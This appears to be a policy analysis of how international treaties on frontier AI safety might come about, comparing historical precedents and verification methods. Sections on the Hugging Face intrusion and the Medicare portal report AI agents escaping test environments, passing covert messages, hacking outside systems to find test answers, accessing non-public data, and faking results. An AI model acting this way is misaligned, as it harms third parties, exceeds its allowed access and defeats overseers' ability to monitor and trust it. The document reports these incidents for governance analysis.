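| Conditional safety treaty | Test models for agreed capabilities, and restrict development once a model has them | Tests for dangerous capabilities, sharing the results, and pausing |
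| Inspection agency, on the nuclear model | Declare large AI facilities and admit international inspectors | Outside audits, access for evaluators, and protection of model weights |
| Technical standards, on the aviation model | Write shared standards into national law and enforce them | Testing before release, incident reports, and use of qualified evaluators |
| Conditional market access | Keep models off their markets unless the developer complies | Whatever the group requires, probably safety frameworks and independent testing |

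### General duties now, or strict duties later

A framework convention is the easiest of these to agree on because it requires little at first. Governments accept a few principles, set up regular meetings, and leave numerical limits, which are harder to agree on, to later protocols. The ozone treaties worked this way, with a general convention in 1985 and strict limits on CFCs two years later. A state can reject a protocol and stay in the talks, and a state that leaves the convention loses little except its place in them.

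The climate treaties followed the same plan with much worse results. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with emission limits for rich countries in 1997. The protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Industries had no cheap substitute for fossil fuels in the 1990s, whereas DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs. Frontier AI is probably more like fossil fuels, since no company stands to sell a safer substitute at five times the price. The Council of Europe has already written a framework convention on AI, so a second one would add little unless it brought in China or dealt more directly with dangerous capabilities.

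A conditional treaty would set out strict duties that took effect only when AI reached an agreed level. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, has proposed a treaty along these lines, in which national AI safety institutes would help decide when a model was too dangerous to develop further. Governments could sign such a treaty without agreeing on how close the danger is. Suppose one state thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be able to design a new biological weapon within five years, and another thinks the chance is 90%. They would not agree to stop development today, but both might promise to stop if AI gained that ability, because the first state would think it unlikely that it would have to stop within the five years.

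If a company in Arden reaches the threshold first, the treaty requires Arden to halt when its lead is most valuable, which gives it a reason to withdraw. With a three-month exit clause, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Arden could give notice and be free to continue three months later. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Negotiators could suspend the right to leave for two years after a model reaches the threshold, but this would make states more reluctant to sign the treaty even as it made their promise more credible.

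The parties would also need a test that companies and models could not cheat on. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. A government that suspected a rival of hiding a model that had already reached the threshold might continue its own work. The declaration avoids most of these problems because its proposed institution would only "convene states" at the threshold. States could easily accept a duty to attend a meeting, but that duty would not make any company stop.

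### Would rivals accept inspectors?

Nuclear inspection is the model most often suggested for AI. [Re]Group Playbook quotes a proposal by leaders of OpenAI for an international authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment. Such an authority would turn several voluntary practices, especially outside evaluation, into duties that states owe each other. A company would also find it harder to dismiss an international body's inspector than an auditor it had hired.

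In the nuclear system, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors count and measure the material, put seals on containers and install cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. If they find that a state has broken the rules, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The system took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 and it began work in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty only began requiring inspection of all civilian nuclear material in states without weapons in 1970.

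[Re]Group Playbook argues that nuclear-style inspection would be nearly impossible for AI, because software is easy to copy and change, while nuclear material is scarce. This is a strong objection to looking for every copy of a model, but a weaker one to monitoring the large data centres that companies need to train the most capable models. Whether such monitoring would work is a technical question.

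The nuclear system has another weakness as a model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, do not have to accept the full inspections required of other members, although they have voluntarily offered some civilian sites for inspection. If AI inspections followed the same pattern, they would cover countries such as Finland and Kenya but not the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. Developing countries would have good reason to complain.

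Rival states may refuse to accept binding duties. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, with inspections. The United States had the only atomic bombs at the time and would have given them up last. China is in a somewhat similar position on AI, since McGuire describes it as behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. It would probably suspect that inspections were meant to preserve the American lead, while American companies would worry that inspectors might steal their model weights. Chan sees very little chance of an arms control treaty for AI any time soon, according to The Straits Times.

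Rival states have accepted inspectors before. From 1988, American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile bases under a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets an international agency inspect private chemical plants in almost every country. Companies can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets, as long as inspectors can still do their checks. The American chemical industry supported the convention. In both cases, however, governments were giving up weapons they had come to value less, and neither Washington nor Beijing currently sees AI that way.

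### Standards for aircraft and standards for models

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for international flight. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and control fares. The United States, which had most of the aircraft, wanted open competition. They never really settled the argument, and governments later dealt with routes in bilateral agreements. But the technical committees agreed on rules for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

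[Re]Group Playbook proposes an "ICAO for AI" that would separate safety from commerce. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, and national regulators apply and enforce them. A state that cannot meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and any state can leave the convention on a year's notice. States still have a strong reason to comply, because other countries must recognise their aircraft's safety certificates only if their requirements meet the minimum standards. An airline from a country with weak rules may be unable to land in the countries it wants to serve.

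For AI, this design would use national laws to make shared tests compulsory before release. It would also cover evaluators, who currently have no agreed international standard. It could copy aviation's approach to accidents, in which investigators look for causes rather than blame, and pilots and airlines can report mistakes without the reports being used against them in court. Regulators can still punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. AI companies might report more near misses under such a rule, although victims could find it harder to sue if the protection extended beyond the reports.

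The design might also be more acceptable to the Trump administration because it leaves enforcement to national governments and doesn't cover competition or export controls. The publisher of [Re]Group Playbook exists to support the UN, so it has an interest in a UN solution, but separating technical rules from commercial ones has a good record. The Hague Rules and the safety-at-sea conventions lasted because states agreed on technical terms and kept competing.

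A country can inspect a foreign aircraft that lands there and refuse it permission to leave. AI models are harder to control this way, however, because people can use them over the internet from almost anywhere, and a company can use one internally without offering it to anyone. The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, but international aviation managed fairly well without it because a badly maintained Soviet aircraft mostly endangered its own passengers. An unsafe AI agent in a country that stayed out of an AI agreement could break into computers in all the others. Aviation experts in 1944 also had decades of crashes to learn from, whereas AI developers still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe.

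### Using the market without Washington or Beijing

A group of middle powers could agree on binding safety duties without the two leading AI countries. Its members would bar any company, wherever it is based, from selling a frontier model to their citizens unless the company meets those duties. The EU's rules already apply to American companies that offer models in Europe. Adding countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore would make it more expensive for a company to stay out of the group's markets. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions similarly gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join. In shipping, port inspectors can check foreign ships without waiting for the country where the ship is registered to act.

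How much the group could demand depends on what its market is worth. Suppose a developer makes $12 billion a year in profit from customers in the group, and independent testing and better security would cost it $3 billion. The developer will comply. If the group also requires the developer to wait 90 days before using each new model in its own research, and the developer puts the cost of that delay at $10 billion a year, the total rises to $13 billion and the developer will do better by leaving the market. A market rule can therefore secure the cheaper safety practices but probably not the most expensive ones. It also has little influence over a company that sells mainly in China or keeps its best model for its own use.

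The group's members would suffer too. Their hospitals and banks might lose access to the best models, and the United States might respond with tariffs. A member could also leave the group in return for a new data centre, and a loose political arrangement would have no penalty for leaving. A treaty with a long notice period for withdrawal would make leaving harder, but the middle powers would have to wait for ratifications, which they hoped to avoid.

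Several possible members are already working closely with Washington. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive AI technology and supply chains, as 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026) reports. China objected to what it called closed and exclusive "small circles". Three of the signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had backed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September. Australia then agreed with China to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Governments working closely with Washington may sincerely support common standards and still hesitate to shut an American model out of their markets.

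## Which preconditions does frontier AI meet?

Seven conditions recur among the private rules that became treaties, and most of the rules that stayed voluntary lacked at least one of them. A government sponsors the proposal. Companies, officials or national laws have already tried the rules in practice. Several countries can see a harm they share. The industry wants the same rules everywhere. National laws or courts put pressure on companies. Outsiders can check who complies. Finally, the states whose companies matter most (for the 1864 Geneva Convention, the states with the armies) take part.

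| Case | Sponsor state | Tried in practice | Shared harm | Industry demand | National pressure | Checkable | Key states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Convention, 1864 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Treaty |
| Safety at sea, 1914 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Treaty, stalled by war |
| Hague Rules on cargo, 1924 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |
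| Tanker discharge limits, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Treaty, poor compliance |
| Oil spill compensation, 1969–71 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Treaties |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Treaties |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Treaty |
| Labour convention after Bhopal, 1993 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Treaty, few parties |
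| Rotterdam Convention on chemicals, 1998 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Treaty |
| Airline liability, 1999 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |
| Infant formula | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No treaty |
| Private security companies | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No treaty |
| Cyberattacks by states | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No treaty |
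| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No treaty on AI safety |

The grades are judgements, and historians could dispute many of them. The grade is "Partly" where an international organisation did much of the work a sponsor state would do, as the IAEA did after Chernobyl.

### Which conditions look necessary?

DuPont in 1986 and Microsoft in 2017 were both powerful American companies asking for an international agreement. The US government wanted limits on CFCs, and these became a treaty. It rejected Microsoft's proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention, which was never adopted. The cases also differed in that DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes, while Microsoft was asking governments to restrain their own spies. Even so, all three failures in the table lacked the support of the key states, as did the labour convention that followed Bhopal,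 which the United States has not ratified.

This finding is partly true by definition. A treaty's success mostly means that the key states have joined, and someone has to invite them, so nearly every successful case will have a sponsor. The other five conditions are more informative.

Treaties can come without a single triggering disaster. Nothing comparable to the sinking of the *Titanic* preceded the Hague Rules or the 1999 airline treaty. The ozone treaty followed a scientific discovery, and the pesticide convention followed years of scattered poisonings. In all four cases, though, companies already faced strict national laws or expected them. The Geneva Convention and the nuclear conventions came about without that pressure, but they followed events that shocked several countries. Governments seem to need at least one of these two conditions, either strict national laws that exist or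 are expected, or a shock felt in several countries. The 1969 limits on tankers' discharges fit this pattern poorly, because oil companies asked for them mainly to replace a rule they thought impossible to obey.

Starting from a text that people have already tried mostly saves negotiating time. Governments agreed on the nuclear conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident, building on existing voluntary guidelines, while the labour convention had no global text to build on and took eight and a half years. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, which also gave governments a reason to act quickly. The Montreal Protocol had no tested text to build on, and governments still agreed on it two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

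The tanker rules are a good test of whether binding rules need industry demand and a way to check compliance. The industry supported discharge limits and opposed segregated ballast tanks, yet governments made both compulsory, so a powerful state can do without the industry's support if it wants a rule badly enough. Ships complied well only with the tank requirement, which inspectors could check. Checking therefore affected whether the rules worked more than whether states adopted them. Between military rivals, it may also affect adoption, because neither will sign if it expects the other to cheat. Of the ten treaty cases, only the Geneva Convention comes close to testing this, and there each army could see whether the other was shelling its hospitals.

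Thirteen cases can't settle much about seven conditions, which have 128 possible combinations even if each is simply present or absent. The cases are also famous, so they leave out the many codes that have been forgotten. Causes overlap, as when the threat of American law increased DuPont's interest in a treaty. Anyone grading a case also knows how it ended, which could bias the grade.

### A sponsor, a tried text and national pressure

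Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. Finland and Norway have gathered support for international control, but no government has invited others to negotiate a treaty. A sponsor may not need to be a great power, since Switzerland and Belgium both succeeded in that role. But Switzerland had the French emperor's backing in 1864, and no comparable power backs Finland and Norway.

Frontier AI meets the second condition, at least for testing and incident reports. Companies have used safety frameworks since 2023, and European law has covered their models since 2025. By comparison, the Hague Rules were a voluntary text for only about a year. The best objection is that companies with such frameworks still had serious incidents in 2026, so governments may be copying something that doesn't work very well. Also, no group of competitors has tried a joint pause. Tens of thousands of people signed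 a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but no developer paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Laws in the European Union, California and China also put pressure on the companies. The Carnegie Endowment describes China's AI rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Chinese regulators have also recently required safeguards against loss of control.

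The pressure is weakest in Washington, which is the main reason to doubt that this condition is met. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The Commerce Department's testing centre has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The FRONTIER Act would create some federal duties, and its sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies that dislike the state laws can still hope that Congress will override them, much as DuPont hoped in the early 1980s to avoid further limits.

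The midterm elections of November 2026 made that less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

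### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do, and was running them as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks themselves. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and data.

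OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the trouble started in May, when agents in training found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages through an internal service for downloading software. A team noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity broke the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages. The managers in charge didn't know about the message board, and the company resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

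The agents were looking for answers to a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Over several days, the agents used exposed login details to enter Hugging Face's systems and ran code on dozens of its servers. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but believed that the marking system also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

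The agents obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials. They also got into four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's 28 July update (2026). In the following week they took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI isolated the main model responsible and delayed training of its most advanced models.

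Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. The company called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last warning people get.

### The Medicare portal and the other breaches

In June, while collecting information on health spending, a task unrelated to hacking, an OpenAI agent got into a non-public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The data were general statistics, and OpenAI's own review found that the agent opened no patient records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

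The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the data involved. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays BBC reporting, OpenAI discovered the breach in August and emailed a government agency's general address on 10 September. The message took several more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard after that.

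*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Albanese called the hack minor. It adds that the agent broke no existing Australian law and that the police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government nevertheless ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans compulsory safety standards, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. It will also consider making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Legislation is due in 2027.

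At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised and supported compulsory reporting. He said the company had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*.

An essay on the Azerbaijani news site Minval lists Anthropic, Google and Meta alongside OpenAI as companies whose models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. A harmful software package that one model had published ran on 15 systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results,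 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Do these incidents amount to a shared disaster?

Frontier AI partly meets the condition of visible shared harm. The incidents were public, and at least one crossed a border. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the disclosed incidents had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Minval essay argues that the incidents are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure by themselves. Government responses so far support this. Australia is changing its own law, as India did after Bhopal, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

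The ozone hole is the best argument for giving these incidents more weight, because it made inaction much harder to defend even though it hadn't visibly injured anyone either. The Hugging Face intrusion had some of the same effect, since Amodei cited it as a reason to slow AI development. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, thinks the intrusion and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. But he guesses that winning over Trump, or enough members to override him, would take another event at least as shocking.

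Sceptics can reply that a company should expect some hacking if it switches off safeguards and asks models to hack. That is a reasonable objection to the Hugging Face incident, but not to the Medicare one, where the agent's task was ordinary research. The public also depends on AI companies for much of what it knows about their incidents, whereas scientists could measure ozone over Antarctica independently.

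### What could inspectors check?

Frontier AI partly meets the condition that compliance can be checked. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity. A model's abilities and the ideas behind it are much harder to inspect than the chips.

| What a treaty might cover | How inspectors could check it | What they might miss |
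|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Visits, video tours, timed signals | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Data centres | Declarations and visits | Small or hidden sites |
| Large training runs | Records of what declared chips are doing | Runs on undeclared chips or below the limit |
| Dangerous abilities | Evaluators with access to the model | Abilities that no test looks for |
| New training methods | Review of methods used on monitored chips | Research done elsewhere |

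*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes physical visits as established but invasive. Timed signals are a new method that needs no visit. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, as the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be distant or the network slow. Export controls could give governments practice with these methods before they needed them for a treaty.

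At first sight, a secret training run would be hard to hide from inspectors because it would need so many chips. Suppose that one chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in about 29 days, while a warehouse with 1,000 smuggled chips would need nearly eight years.

That advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If the number of calculations needed to train the same model halved every year, then after five years the warehouse could train it in about three months. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that experts regularly revise thresholds, because better methods will make any fixed threshold outdated. They also want chips that enforce training limits by themselves, but acknowledge that not all of their proposed mechanisms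 are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. A country might accept a ban on large training runs while its companies continue to serve customers with existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks meant to distinguish these uses on declared chips. According to the paper, such checks could keep new methods off the largest known sites but could not stop a secret data centre from developing and using them. Rivals also need equipment that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record data entering and leaving a group of AI chips when neither side trusts the other's processors.

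AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors with access to digital records, staff and buildings could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane leaving a runway. This is plausible for sites that inspectors know about, but less so for hidden ones. Chips may also already be getting past existing controls. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China.

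Counting chips can't show whether a model is safe, so a treaty would probably need evaluators inside the companies too. The investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face shows why this would be difficult. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had been exchanging messages since May. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. A company that grants this access voluntarily can choose its limits, but under a treaty states would have to agree on them and protect the company's secrets from foreign inspectors.

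### Industry demand and competition law

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework that could slow AI development. Several chief executives have since supported slowing down together. Each company fears that if it slows alone, a less careful rival will overtake it. This problem is much like the boiler makers', and it gives companies a reason to want common rules.

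Frontier AI only partly meets the condition of industry demand, because other companies disagree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has not endorsed a joint slowdown. The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of seeking "regulation designed to favour them over competitors", in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Much of the lobbying also concerns uniform rules within the United States, which a company can want without wanting a treaty. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, would override some state laws, according to Baker Botts. Under the bill, a court could block a model only to avert an imminent disaster with losses above $1 billion or over 50 people killed or badly hurt.

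If the companies tried to slow down by private agreement, they could break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including a bare agreement between competitors to produce less. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

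Felstead shows that the legal risk rises with the strength of the promise. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses, a court might still see a joint restraint. A formal agreement carries the most risk, because the firm commitments, notice to the other companies, checks and penalties it needs to be effective would also prove to a court that the competitors had made a deal.

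A safety motive may not exempt AI companies' agreements from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. Some lawyers think AI is different. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. The article also describes a European case in which carmakers paid about $1 billion in fines for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. Competition law can therefore also protect safety, by penalizing companies that agree to do only the minimum.

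Plenty of cooperation is probably lawful. Companies can share technical information about attacks and jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. US officials are sceptical that companies need an antitrust exemption to do more. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concern. But official advice often takes months, and the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors are no longer in force, according to Just Security. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to put an exemption for AI into the annual defence bill.

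Tanker owners tried out their compensation scheme before governments wrote one into law, but these limits make it hard for AI companies to try out a joint pause before a treaty requires one. The limits also give a company that wants everyone to slow down a stronger reason to ask for legislation, because companies that slow down to obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest answer but the least likely in the near term.

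### The states whose companies matter

Frontier AI does not meet the last condition. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, The Straits Times reports. The two countries' channel for reporting incidents was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

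A more hopeful reading is possible, because both governments are talking about incidents and China already regulates its own developers. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both would benefit from sharing research on testing and safeguards. Duties to test models and report accidents would not weaken either side's position much, whereas the American government would see a pause as giving up its lead. This grade could change within months if that government changed its mind, as the Reagan administration did when it moved from indifference about CFCs to support for limits.

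In the table, frontier AI's grades are closest to those of private security companies, which have no treaty. They are also fairly close to those of the Rotterdam Convention, which had better checking and included more of the key states. The grades are too rough to support a forecast, but they suggest that another round of company promises would add little, because AI already has texts to work from.

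### Speed, military value and harm that comes too late

None of the older industries changed as fast as AI. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete alone doubles about every four months. The Montreal Protocol took fifteen and a half months to enter into force, which was quick for a treaty. If AI kept up that pace over the same period, AI systems that could do one day's work when governments adopted a treaty could do about three working weeks' work when it took effect. The trend may slow, as Anthropic admits.

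Faster amendment procedures help only a little. The tacit acceptance procedure for safety at sea still takes at least eighteen months from adoption to effect, and usually two and a half years. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to EU law, which lets the Commission update the compute threshold for AI models without full parliamentary approval. A treaty could give an expert committee similar powers, but states rarely delegate that much on matters they consider vital to their security.

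The military value of frontier AI is a harder obstacle. Governments accepted the Geneva Convention, which let armies keep their weapons, but refused a cyber treaty that would have taken some away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that US Vice-President JD Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he didn't know and wondered whether China would pause too.

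Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can sometimes limit a technology they both want for war, but the Minval essay warns against taking too much comfort from this precedent. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to build the bomb and succeeded. In addition, most AI developers are private companies with strong commercial reasons to continue their work.

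Governments that wrote the older treaties could also learn from disasters. After the *Titanic* sank, for example, ships carried enough lifeboats. An AI system that escaped control or helped someone start a pandemic might do so much harm that a treaty afterwards would be too late. Wiblin fears that companies will build dangerous systems that can hide the danger, in which case there may be no clear warning beforehand either. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is.

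The ozone treaty is the best precedent for acting early, but scientists could measure the damage as it accumulated and largely agreed on its cause, advantages that AI lacks. Governments that make rules before a disaster also have less evidence about which ones work, and may end up relying on the largest companies to tell them. Wiblin recommends drafting careful legislation now, so that it is ready if a worse incident suddenly makes politicians willing to act. The IAEA similarly had guidelines ready before Chernobyl, though they did nothing to prevent the explosion.
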